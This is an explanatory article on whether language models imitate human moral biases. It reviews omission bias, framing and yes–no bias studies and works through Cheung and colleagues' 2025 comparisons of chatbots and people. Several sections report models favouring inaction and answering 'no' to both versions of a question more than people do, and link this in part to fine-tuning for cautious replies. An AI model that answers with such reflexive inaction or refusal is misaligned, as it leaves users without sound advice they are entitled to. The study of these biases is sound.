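# Amplified human moral biases in language models as evidence of imitation

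## What are omission bias, framing effects and yes–no bias?

Omission bias, framing effects and yes–no bias are three ways a choice can depend on something other than its consequences. Psychologists have studied the first two in people for decades. The third is known mainly from research on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When researchers give people and these models the same moral dilemmas, some of the human biases appear more strongly in the models. One possible explanation is that the models copy human verdicts. To judge that explanation, readers need to know what the biases are, how strong they are in people, and how a chatbot produces an answer.

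Omission bias is a preference for inaction over action even when inaction leads to an equal or worse outcome. For example, a parent shows omission bias by refusing a vaccine that has a small chance of killing their child, even though the disease has a larger chance of doing so. Action–inaction asymmetry is a broader term for any difference in judgment that depends on whether an outcome results from action or inaction.

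A framing effect occurs when people judge the same choice differently because it is described differently. For example, a shopper might like yoghurt labelled "95% fat-free" but avoid the same yoghurt labelled "5% fat". Yes–no bias is a tendency to answer with one word, usually "no", whichever option that word stands for. A friend who answers "no" to both "Should I take the job?" and "Should I turn the job down?" has given no usable advice.

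A single answer rarely shows which of these biases produced it. A parent might say "no" to the question "Should I have my child vaccinated?" because they prefer not to vaccinate or because they tend to say "no". Reversing the question to "Should I leave my child unvaccinated?" separates the two, since a parent who prefers not to vaccinate will now say "yes", while one who tends to say "no" will say it again. Testing for omission bias requires changing what happens if the parent does nothing. For example, the school could vaccinate every child unless a parent objects. A parent who dislikes the vaccine will then object, whereas one who dislikes acting will let the vaccination go ahead. Paired frames are two versions of a dilemma, like these, that have the same two possible outcomes but differ in which one follows from inaction.

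Yes–no bias produces a framing effect, because reversing the question changes which option "yes" stands for but not the options themselves. It deserves its own name because the bias comes from the words "yes" and "no" rather than from how the options are described.

### Omission bias in people

Ritov and Baron (1990) tested the vaccine case in *Reluctance to vaccinate*. They asked 53 undergraduates to imagine a disease that kills 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the disease completely, but its side effects would kill some children, not necessarily those the disease would have killed. The students gave the highest vaccine death rate at which the government should still make the vaccine compulsory. Anyone who cared only about the number of deaths would accept 9 in 10,000, since that still saves one life. Only 9% of the students did so. Another 57% set the limit between 1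 and 8, and 23% would accept no deaths from the vaccine.

Some of those students objected to compulsion itself, which makes the result harder to interpret. But in a second experiment, students decided about both a law and a child of their own, and the average limits were nearly the same, at 5.8 deaths in 10,000 for the law and 5.5 for the child.

Two variations show that the students objected more to deaths that would not have happened without the vaccine than to other deaths among vaccinated children. When the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway, the share accepting the maximum risk rose from 9% to 47%. When vaccinated children died because the vaccine had failed to protect them, students deciding for their own child accepted about 7 deaths in 10,000. Several students explained this distinction in terms of responsibility, and one wrote, "It would have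 been my fault if the child died from the vaccine."

Ritov and Baron also asked 40 students how many children the flu would have to kill before they would vaccinate. The average answer was 2,584 flu deaths when the vaccine would kill 10 per 100,000 children, and 10,693 when it would kill 1,000 per 100,000. A few very high answers can inflate these averages, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

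Questions like these mix a moral judgment with arithmetic. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) tested the moral judgment without the arithmetic. In one of its stories, John is about to play a tennis final against Ivan, a much better player, and knows that the house salad dressing will make Ivan ill. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it unprompted and John says nothing. Ivan falls ill and John wins either way. Of 57 students who rated John's morality, 65% thought his silence less bad than his recommendation, and only one thought it worse. In a second story, a witness either lies to the police or withholds the truth, and 68% thought withholding the truth less bad than lying, while none thought it worse.

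The students may have assumed that John wanted the result less when he stayed silent. To check, Spranca and colleagues rewrote the story so that John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it. Of 36 new participants, 33 judged his intention the same in both endings. Ten of those 33 still judged the recommendation more immoral, and nobody judged the silence more immoral. A smaller share of people showed the bias than before, but the researchers had also changed how they asked the question.

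In these stories the outcomes are equal, but fewer people will accept a worse outcome to avoid acting. In another experiment by Spranca and colleagues, 48 participants rated two options for a patient with an infection: doing nothing, with a 20% chance of brain damage, or carrying out a procedure with a 15% chance. Each participant rated them as the doctor, as the patient and as a health official. In 13% of these comparisons, the participant rated doing nothing above the safer procedure. When the two risks were swapped, participants favoured the riskier procedure in only 2% of comparisons. People don't always prefer inaction, and Ritov and Baron mention earlier work in which people preferred action when the decision-maker held a position of responsibility.

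*Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) summarises criticisms of the early experiments. The decision researchers Connolly and Reb argued that vaccination is too complicated a case to support a general bias, and that asking people simply whether they would vaccinate would reveal more than asking them to balance probabilities. Critics also suspected that the effect depends on showing one person both versions side by side. Jamison and colleagues tested this by repeating the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one ending of each story. Participants again rated the active wrongdoer as more immoral, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations. This measure, written *d*, divides the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread of individual answers; researchers conventionally call 0.5 a medium effect. In this design,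 however, participants also thought the active wrongdoer had a stronger intention to harm, so part of the difference in ratings may reflect judgments about motive.

The meta-analysis *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 49 effects from 21 samples and found a similar overall effect of 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). Some tests suggested publication bias towards positive results, but the effect remained after most corrections for it. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. This matters for comparisons with language models, because researchers often give them dilemmas about what to do rather than whom to blame.

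### Framing effects and the trolley problem

The standard demonstration of framing is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave to students in the United States and Canada. The students chose between two programmes to fight an unusual disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students read about the same two programmes, described by deaths instead of lives saved. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

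Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people weigh risky options. On this account people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life adds less than the one before. Write *v* for the value a person places on an outcome. The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so the options look like gains, and saving 200 people is worth more than a third of saving 600:

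*v*(200) > ⅓ · *v*(600)

The sure programme therefore looks better. The word "die" moves the reference point to no deaths. The options now look like losses, and 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which makes the gamble look better. (The theory has a second part, about how people distort probabilities, that pushes the same way in the first version.)

To measure framing effects on moral judgment in general, McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same moral matter in positive or negative terms. In experiments that gave each description to a different group, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, which fell to 0.22 after a correction for unpublished null results. The typical human effect is therefore real but small, and the disease problem's swing of 50 percentage points is unusually large.

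Research on models also often uses two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. In both versions, one death would save five people, but people are less willing to sacrifice the man on the footbridge. *A moral Turing test* (2026) labels this pattern a "moral framing effect", but a framing effect in the sense used here requires different descriptions of the same act. Pushing a man and pulling a switch are different acts, and somebody may have a reason to treat them differently.

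Another drawback of both trolley cases is that saving more lives always requires action, so a refusal to push could come from a rule against killing or from a reluctance to do anything. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a version that distinguishes these motives. A man is about to fall off the bridge by accident, and the bystander could catch his arm. If he falls, his body will stop the trolley and save the five. A person who wants to save the most lives pushes the man in the original case and lets him fall in the new one. A person who prioritizes the duty to the one man refuses to push him in the original case and catches his arm in the new one. Someone who does nothing in both cases fits neither pattern, and the review classifies that response as omission bias.

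### Yes–no bias and the human habit of agreeing

Acquiescence is survey researchers' term for people's tendency to agree with a statement, or to answer "yes", regardless of its content. It shows when a respondent agrees with a claim and, elsewhere in the questionnaire, with its opposite. Common explanations are that people want to be polite and that agreeing takes less effort than looking for objections. Survey designers guard against acquiescence by wording some items in reverse, so that agreeing does not always express the same view, or by asking people to choose between two stated positions.

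Acquiescence is a tendency to answer "yes", so a tendency to answer "no" would not be a stronger form of it, even though both are habits of answering.

A large language model (LLM) can consistently answer "no" for several reasons. Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that a "no" combines a verdict on the proposal, a particular word, and a position in the printed list of options. Researchers can't tell these influences apart if they ask the question in only one form. Asking "do you oppose this?" instead of "do you approve?" changes which option the word stands for, and printing "no" before "yes" changes its position. Replacing both words with the letters A and B removes the effect of the words, so researchers can look for a remaining preference for approving or rejecting, regardless of the proposal.

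### How a chatbot is made and questioned

A chatbot begins as a base model, a program trained to predict text. Developers have it guess each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of writing, most of it by people. After each guess, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token slightly more probable. Given a moral dilemma, a base model continues the text in some plausible way, perhaps with an answer or perhaps with a second dilemma, as in an exam paper.

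Chatbot fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train the model further on material that people have selected and on people's scores of its replies. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters score sample replies for qualities such as helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Human judgment therefore affects the model both through the writing that the base model learns to predict and through the later examples and ratings.

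Researchers usually compare a model with people by giving it a dilemma and asking it to choose from a fixed set of answers, a format known as forced choice. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), for instance, reports giving ChatGPT and Anthropic's Sonnet the same wording and answer options that human participants had seen. When a model declined to answer, the researchers sent a standard follow-up asking it to choose.

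The same model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, because it does not compute a single reply. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls the conversion. If token *i* has score *zᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

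*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

where the sum runs over all the possible tokens. Take a model that gives "no" a probability of 70% and "yes" 30% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the probability of "no" rises to about 84%, and as the temperature approaches zero the model says "no" practically every time. A low temperature can therefore make a mild leaning look like a firm conviction.

Researchers deal with the randomness by asking each question repeatedly and counting the answers. Huang set the temperature to 1 and sent every question as a fresh request, so that no earlier answer could influence a later one. The resulting percentages show how one model's answers vary, whereas percentages in a human survey show how many people gave each answer. If 70% of a model's replies to a question are "no", asking it another thousand times measures that split more precisely but adds no new respondents.

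## Why would a shared bias suggest that a model is imitating people?

A shared bias can be evidence of imitation because reasoning alone would be unlikely to produce it. When people and language models agree on a verdict that has good reasons behind it, each could have worked it out separately. When they agree on something that no good reason supports, it is more likely that the models picked it up from people. In steps, the argument is:

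1. People's moral judgments have a quirk that no good reason supports.
2. A mind that derived its verdicts from reasons would probably lack that quirk.
3. Language models have the quirk.
4. So language models probably took it from people.

Much of the evidence about models comes from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). The paper found that models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than a representative sample of Americans did. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", unlike the people in the sample.

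Even if every step holds, the conclusion applies only to the shared bias. A model could have copied people's reluctance to act and still derive many other verdicts from reasons. Showing that models imitate human morality in general requires a further argument.

Critics can also argue that there are good reasons for the quirk. Some philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and on their view part of what looks like omission bias is a considered moral position. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that cognitive biases serve people well in many, though not all, situations. Such a useful habit might develop in any mind that has to make decisions under uncertainty, without copying people.

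### Shared mistakes in manuscripts and species

Editors of old texts use the same kind of inference. The author's own copy has usually disappeared, so they compare mistakes to work out how the surviving manuscripts are related. The University of Helsinki's reference entry *Error, conjunctive* gives a simplified example from a commentary by Thomas Aquinas. One manuscript has the Latin *omnia* ("all") in a phrase about the cause of all existing things. Two others have *divina* ("divine"), which doesn't fit the context. Two scribes are unlikely to have made that mistake independently. If other errors show that neither manuscript derives from the other, both go back to a lost copy that already had *divina*.

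Correct readings shared by two manuscripts are not evidence that the two are closely related, because, as the University of Helsinki's *Common errors method* explains, the manuscript from which all the copies descend would already have contained those readings.

Some shared errors are also poor evidence. According to the University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant*, a useful error is one that scribes would not easily make independently and could not easily correct. Two scribes might independently skip the same line, for instance, because it ends with the same word as the line above. And if any careful scribe would fix an error, a manuscript without it may still be a copy. Similarly, if developers can easily train a bias away, its absence from a model doesn't show that the model worked out its verdicts independently.

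Scribes sometimes consulted more than one manuscript, so a shared error shows where a scribe got that word, but not where the rest of the text came from. For the same reason, a bias copied from people is only weak evidence that a model copied its other verdicts.

Asking whether a model copied people is more like asking whether two species share an ancestor than like comparing manuscripts, which editors already know are copies. In *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin's Origin*, Sober (2010) contrasts two similarities between species. Humans and monkeys both have tailbones, and this is evidence of common ancestry because tailbones are useless to humans. Sharks and dolphins both have a torpedo shape, but that shape helps large animals hunt in water, so natural selection could well have produced it twice.

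### How strong is the evidence?

Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, measure this kind of evidence with a likelihood ratio. An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and dividing one probability by the other gives the strength of the evidence. For a quirk that people are known to have, the ratio is

Pr(model has the quirk | imitation) / Pr(model has the quirk | derivation)

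Sober and Steel show that when a recent common ancestor would make a match almost certain, the likelihood ratio is roughly 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that a species has the trait anyway. For models, *p* is the probability that a mind deriving its verdicts from reasons would have the quirk. If *p* is 0.1, the ratio is about 10. If nearly any such mind would reach the same verdict, so that *p* is 0.95, the ratio is about 1.05, which is almost no evidence of copying.

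A shared trait is stronger evidence of a common source when it is less likely to arise independently, whether or not it is a mistake. Nearly all organisms use the same genetic code, and biologists count this as strong evidence of common ancestry even though the code is useful to all of them. Similarly, a model that illustrated every dilemma with a runaway trolley would almost certainly have learned the example from human writing, although there is nothing wrong with the example.

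Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model that imitates people has an 80% chance of showing omission bias, and a model that derives its verdicts has a 10% chance. Finding the bias then multiplies the odds of imitation by 0.8/0.1 = 8. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the odds of imitation at 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. Someone who began at 4 to 1 against imitation should move to 2 to 1 in favour, or about 67%.

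### Three explanations and what they predict

That calculation leaves out a third possibility. The bias could be a by-product of how developers make chatbots or how researchers question them. A model might learn during fine-tuning that cautious replies score well, then apply that habit to dilemmas where caution isn't obviously right. Or it might respond to the wording and order of the answer choices instead of the dilemma.

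There is good evidence that answer formats affect models' responses. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Huang measured how far reversing a question shifted models' answers, on a scale from −1 to 1. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, scored −0.91, of which −0.70 came from a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 from a bias towards the option printed last. When neutral letters replaced the answer words, the model showed no clear preference for rejecting proposals.

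In the invented example, suppose a by-product of this kind has a 60% chance of producing apparent omission bias. If the three explanations were equally likely beforehand, finding the bias changes their probabilities to 53% for imitation, 40% for a by-product and 7% for derivation. The bias is still strong evidence against derivation, but imitation is now only slightly more likely than not.

A bias that people lack, such as a tendency to answer "no", shifts the probabilities further. If a "no" bias has a 50% chance of appearing as a by-product and a 5% chance under either of the other explanations, adding it to the calculation lowers the probability of imitation to 12% and raises that of the by-product explanation to 87%. These figures assume that a single explanation covers both biases. It may not, since a model could have copied omission bias from people and acquired its "no" bias in fine-tuning.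 But a model that simply reproduced human answers would not say "no" more often than people do, so copying alone can't explain its answers.

The explanations differ in what they predict about a bias:

| | Copying from human text | Derivation from reasons | By-product of fine-tuning or answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Same as in people | Towards inaction only where a reason favours it | May match people or run the other way |
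| Size | Similar to people's; larger if the model always gives the commonest human answer | No larger than the reasons justify | Unrelated to its size in people |
| Base models | Present | Depends on how well the model can reason | Absent or weaker if fine-tuning is the cause; possibly present if the format is |
| Rewording | Changes answers where it changes people's | No effect if the choice is the same | Changes answers even where people's stay the same |
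| Deliberation | Little change, or a new justification for the same answer | Bias shrinks | Could shrink, persist or change form |

The size of a model's bias is limited evidence about whether the model is imitating people. Suppose 60% of people choose inaction in some dilemma. A model that reproduced the human mix of answers would choose inaction 60% of the time, while one that always gave the most common answer would choose it every time. Imitation can therefore amplify a bias, but only where most people show it. In Spranca and colleagues' medical experiment, only a small minority of ratings showed the bias, so a model that copied the majority there would show none.

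Base models offer a sharper test. Cheung and colleagues' comparison of models with and without fine-tuning suggests that the bias probably comes from fine-tuning. That would be evidence against copying from text, but people also influence fine-tuning. If raters prefer inaction and reward replies that agree with them, the model has still learned a human judgment, only at a later stage of training.

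The effect of deliberation is harder to interpret. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) found that models showed less omission bias when prompts encouraged them to consider moral principles before answering yes or no. This would be expected if models derive their answers from moral principles, but the prompts could also have reduced the bias by weakening a habit of answering "no".

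Their paired frames can't fully separate omission bias from a habit of saying "no". For example, they asked models whether to have a friend put down a badly injured deer and, in a second frame, whether to stop a friend who was about to do so. They counted "no" to both as omission bias, but a model that says "no" out of habit would give the same answers. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" in the second frame would help, since "yes" would then mean inaction.

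They also found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended action in both frames in 23% of scenarios and inaction in both in only 6%. Copying a human preference for inaction would not produce that pattern.

### Moral mimicry

The idea that language models imitate human morality predates this research. In *Moral Mimicry*, Simmons (2022) used the title phrase to mean a model's ability to reproduce the moral biases of a social group. The study drew on moral foundations theory, which holds that human morality rests on concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. According to the theory, American liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives rely on all five more evenly.

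Simmons asked each model to justify a given verdict on each of 3,000 short scenarios as a liberal or a conservative, then used three dictionaries of moral vocabulary to measure which moral foundations the replies appealed to. Across four models, five foundations and three dictionaries, 49 of the 60 differences between liberal and conservative replies ran in the direction moral foundations theory predicts. The other 11 were smaller than one percentage point. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models, clearly in Meta's OPT family (a correlation of 0.69) but only weakly in OpenAI's GPT-3 family (0.23).

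This shows that models can imitate a group's moral language when asked, but not that they imitate people without being asked. A model that can write as either a liberal or a conservative may still have moral tendencies that don't come from imitation. The prompts also supplied the verdict, so only the arguments for it came from the models.

Later work has studied models' decisions and internal activity as well as their vocabulary. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that, when asked to donate, models prompted to prioritise avoiding harm gave 39% less than models prompted to prioritise loyalty. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined the internal activity of 14 models. For each moral foundation, such as loyalty, they averaged a model's activity on scenarios about that foundation and subtracted its average on contrasting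 scenarios. This gave a direction in the model's internal space that represents the foundation. The directions matched people's labels for the moral content of Reddit posts, and adding a direction to a model's activity shifted its moral judgments predictably. Base models already had this structure, and fine-tuning selectively changed it.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the models do more than mimic moral language. Their evidence counts against the idea that models only match surface wording, but it is compatible with imitation in the sense used here, because a model that predicts what people would say about betrayal needs a good internal representation of what people regard as betrayal.

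Evidence that models can reason about morality doesn't rule out imitation either. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to write marking guides for a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had already written guides. Guides by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' content. Finding the relevant considerations is part of deriving a verdict, but a model could list them and then give the answer that people usually give instead of deriving one from them. The right output therefore doesn't show whether reasoning or imitation produced it, which researchers have called the "facsimile problem".

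### What is at stake for moral realism

The question also matters for metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and some realists expect fully rational minds to converge on those truths. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that people would largely agree if they knew the relevant facts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. If this also holds for artificial minds, a model that reaches the same moral verdicts as humans might seem to support realism.

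Moral agreement between a model and people is evidence for moral truths only if the model reached its judgments independently. In the same way, a second astronomer's measurement of a planet's orbit confirms the first only if it wasn't copied. A model that copied people's moral judgments would agree with them whether or not moral truths exist.

A defender of convergence can reply that learning from people doesn't rule out thinking independently later, just as students can come to correct their teachers. The relevant agreement would then be among models that had dropped common human biases and could explain why. Even this evidence is ambiguous, because philosophers and psychologists have criticised omission bias in print, and a model might be copying them. Biased models are not a counterexample to Parfit's claim, which concerns minds free of distortion. But if realists attribute every disagreement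 to distortion, no evidence could count against them.

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, by contrast, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a highly capable AI need not value what people value. Agreement between today's models and people doesn't refute this, because the thesis is about which minds are possible, and developers trained these models on human writing. Realists can fairly reply that the thesis concerns goals, while Parfit's claim concerns beliefs, so an AI could correctly believe that cruelty is wrong and not care.

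Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, challenges realism on the grounds that evolution has strongly shaped what people value. Realists must explain how that influence relates to the moral truth. If the two are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence for human values to match the truth. If they are related, realists have to say that natural selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths, but it is simpler to suppose that certain attitudes helped those ancestors survive and reproduce. Street concludes that values depend on the attitudes of those who hold them. On that view, minds with different starting attitudes could reason perfectly well and still disagree.

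Realists have answered both parts of the dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to a link between moral attitudes and moral facts fail. Others reply that Street's argument would equally undermine realism about reasons for belief, and that it is much harder to accept that what people have reason to believe depends on their attitudes (set out in *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma*, Harvard University, 2011).

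Evidence from language models can't settle this dispute while the models learn their values from people. If evolution distorted human judgment, a model that copies that judgment will be distorted too, and its agreement with people won't reveal the error. If human judgment is broadly right, the model's will be too, but their agreement still won't be independent confirmation.

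## What happened when models and people were given the same dilemmas?

Cheung and colleagues found the models' strong preference for inaction, and most models' bias towards "no", in three studies published in June 2025. They gave the same dilemmas to language models and to 1,250 people. (A fourth study compared models with and without chatbot fine-tuning.)

Cheung and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1-Instruct. The human participants in Study 1 were a representative sample of 285 Americans. Study 2 had 474 participants and Study 3 had 491. The researchers preregistered both of these later studies, filing their plans before collecting the data.

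Some prompts asked the models for advice on a dilemma, while others asked them to answer as a research participant would. The second kind explicitly asks for imitation, so a model that leans further towards inaction than real participants has predicted their answers wrongly. But a model could give advice without considering what people usually choose. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the biases appeared with different ways of prompting, so wrong predictions about participants can't be the only cause.

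Some researchers have proposed using models in place of people in psychology experiments. Based on these results, such experiments would overestimate omission bias and could find a preference for "no" that real participants don't have.

### Study 1: moral rules and shared resources

Study 1 used 22 dilemmas. In 13 of them, a moral rule conflicted with cost–benefit reasoning, which the paper defines, in a passage quoted by Huang, as "committing sacrificial harm or breaking a moral rule for the greater good". The courtroom drama *Terror* is about a conflict of this kind. A fighter pilot disobeys orders and shoots down a hijacked airliner, killing 164 people, because it is heading for a stadium that holds 70,000. About 36% of people who saw the play found the pilot guilty, according to *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*. The same paper gives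 the everyday example of choosing between telling a friend the truth about their bad cooking and telling a white lie.

As in the footbridge case, a guilty verdict on the pilot could come from a rule against killing or from a dislike of drastic action. To tell which, researchers would need a second version of the story, in which the passengers die unless the pilot acts.

Cheung and colleagues used dilemmas that were more realistic than the usual trolley problems, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide or report unethical practices at work. Huang, who reused the stories to test newer models, traces them to dilemmas based on historical events. Huang lists 13 stories, including ones about a tyrannicide, a lifeboat and a ransom in the Sahara. Six of the 13 have both an action and an omission version.

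People showed some preference for inaction in these dilemmas, but the models showed a stronger one and usually endorsed doing nothing. Dolan reports that this held whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Strict rule-following would therefore not explain the result, because a model that only followed rules would have no reason to avoid actions that broke none.

The other nine dilemmas were collective action problems, in which a person's own interest conflicts with the good of a group. Examples include saving water during a drought and giving money to people in greater need. Here the models were more altruistic than the participants.

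Some of that altruism may depend on whether helping required action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it didn't.

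These figures fit the published finding that models were more altruistic overall. If the questions were split evenly between the two types, the models would have chosen the altruistic option about 75% of the time, and people about 50%. All of the difference would come from cases where helping meant carrying on as before.

The reported pattern looks like the result of two preferences of similar strength, one for helping and one for inaction. A model with only a strong preference for inaction would rarely have helped when helping required action. Suppose a model starts at a 50% chance of helping, and a preference for helping adds 25 percentage points. A preference for inaction then adds another 25 when helping requires no action, and subtracts 25 when it does. The model would help 50% of the time when helping requires action and 100% of the time when it doesn't, which is close to the reported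 99.25%.

However, the example 404 Media gives for the 99.25% figure is confusing. It describes someone who hates their job but helps many people by doing it, and contrasts the questions "do you quit?" and "do you stay?" Quitting is the action in both cases, so the rewording changes only what "yes" means. To make the altruistic option require action, the story would have to change, for example to someone deciding whether to leave a job that helps nobody for one that helps people.

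### Telling a preference for inaction from a habit of saying "no"

As in the vaccination example, separating omission bias from yes–no bias requires changing both the situation and the question. Another of 404 Media's examples allows a full comparison. You are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem, so helping means leaving the call. In a second version the meeting hasn't started and you are already sitting with your roommate, so helping means staying where you are. Each situation allows two opposite questions, and the table shows how three imaginary respondents would answer all four. (The last question is an addition that completes the set.)

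| Situation and question | "Yes" means | Always helps | Always prefers inaction | Always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call: "Do you leave the meeting to help?" | Acting and helping | Yes | No | No |
| On the call: "Do you stay in the meeting?" | Not acting and not helping | No | Yes | No |
| With the roommate: "Do you go to the meeting?" | Acting and not helping | No | No | No |
| With the roommate: "Do you stay with your roommate?" | Not acting and helping | Yes | Yes | No |

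All three respondents say "no" to going to the meeting, so that answer alone doesn't show why they chose it. The two questions in which "yes" means acting aren't enough either, because the respondent who prefers inaction and the one who always says "no" would give identical answers. All four questions together distinguish the three respondents.

The same comparison works for percentages. Let *y*₁ to *y*₄ be the proportions of "yes" answers to the four questions, in the order of the table. Omission bias is the average "yes" rate when "yes" means inaction, minus the average when "yes" means action:

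omission bias = ½(*y*₂ + *y*₄) − ½(*y*₁ + *y*₃)

This is also how much more often the respondent helps when helping requires no action. The bias towards "no" is the overall proportion of "no" answers minus the proportion of "yes" answers:

"no" bias = 1 − ½(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃ + *y*₄)

Suppose a model says "yes" to the four questions 30%, 60%, 10% and 80% of the time. Its omission bias is 70% − 20%, or 50 percentage points. It says "yes" 45% of the time overall and "no" 55%, so its bias towards "no" is 10 points. If all four percentages fell by the same number of points, its bias towards "no" would increase and its omission bias would stay the same.

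The calculation assumes that the two situations differ only in which option requires action, but this is rarely true of real stories. Walking out of a meeting might be ruder than failing to turn up, which would give a respondent a reason to treat the situations differently. Staying with the roommate is inaction only in a loose sense, since the person still has to listen and help. The choice is really between carrying on and changing course, so a preference for inaction in such a story may be a preference for keeping things as they are.

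A different kind of story could separate these two preferences. If a charity donation will lapse unless the donor renews it, doing nothing causes a change and acting prevents one. A donor who dislikes acting will let the donation lapse, while one who dislikes change will renew it.

### Study 2: the same choices in different words

In Study 2, Cheung and colleagues rewrote the moral dilemmas to present the same choice in logically equivalent versions. The models again showed omission bias. Most were also biased towards "no", so rewording a question could reverse their decision or advice. According to Dolan, the human participants' answers were relatively stable.

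The models still showed omission bias when the researchers varied the wording, so a habit of saying "no" probably doesn't explain all of the bias.

An earlier draft of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, provides some further evidence that omission bias and the bias toward answering "no" are separate. The draft reports a "no" bias in every model except GPT-4o, but makes no such exception for omission bias. If GPT-4o preferred inaction without preferring the word "no", a "no" bias can't have caused its omission bias. The two versions don't report exactly the same data, since Study 2 had 490 participants in the draft and 474 in the published version.

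The researchers' rewording of the questions makes the "no" bias harder to interpret. Huang describes the original rewordings as exchanges of the full question, so that the new one asks about the opposite course of action. For example, "Do you leave the meeting?" might become "Do you stay in the meeting?" This reverses the meaning of "yes", but it also draws attention to a different option and can make staying sound like something a person actively does. A model might respond to any of these changes. Huang's own test changed only one word, from "approve" to "oppose", and kept the rest of the question the same.

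### Study 3: everyday problems from Reddit

The historical dilemmas are unlike most problems people bring to a chatbot. For Study 3, Cheung and colleagues adapted dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they are in the wrong. The stories covered topics such as roommates, pregnancy and the family dog. The models again showed both biases.

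According to 404 Media, the yes–no bias in these dilemmas (the average difference between "yes" and "no") was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. The models' bias was therefore about two to seven times as large as the human one.

If the gap is the percentage of "no" answers minus the percentage of "yes" answers, a gap of 33.7 points means that the model said "no" about 67% of the time. It would then answer "no" to both versions of a question in at least a third of cases, because a pair with one "yes" and one "no" adds nothing to the gap, so the surplus of "no" answers has to come from pairs with two. For the model with the smallest gap, the minimum would be about one case in ten.

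Answering "no" to both versions of a question is not always contradictory, though. According to 404 Media, the researchers compared "Am I the asshole for doing X?" with "Am I the asshole if I don't do X?" Someone who thinks both choices are acceptable can sensibly answer "no" to each. The same is true of "Should I go?" and "Should I stay?" if "should" means having a duty. But answering "no" to both "Do you leave the meeting?" and "Do you stay in the meeting?" is contradictory, because one of the two has to happen.

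Some of the models' "no" answers might therefore express a coherent view that either choice is permissible. But people could have read the questions the same way, so this would explain the difference only if the models were more tolerant than people of both choices, or more likely to read "should" as a matter of duty.

The human gap of 4.6 points could be chance or a real bias, depending partly on how many answers it is based on. If each of the 491 participants had answered one question, with half of them seeing each wording, chance would produce gaps with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so a gap of 4.6 would be unremarkable. If each participant had given several answers, the measurement would be more precise, and the same gap might be a small but real effect.

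### Which bias is amplified, and which is new?

Cheung and colleagues conclude that models amplify people's omission bias and have a yes–no bias that people lack. Vanessa Cheung told 404 Media that the yes–no bias was surprising because "it's not something that's shown in humans".

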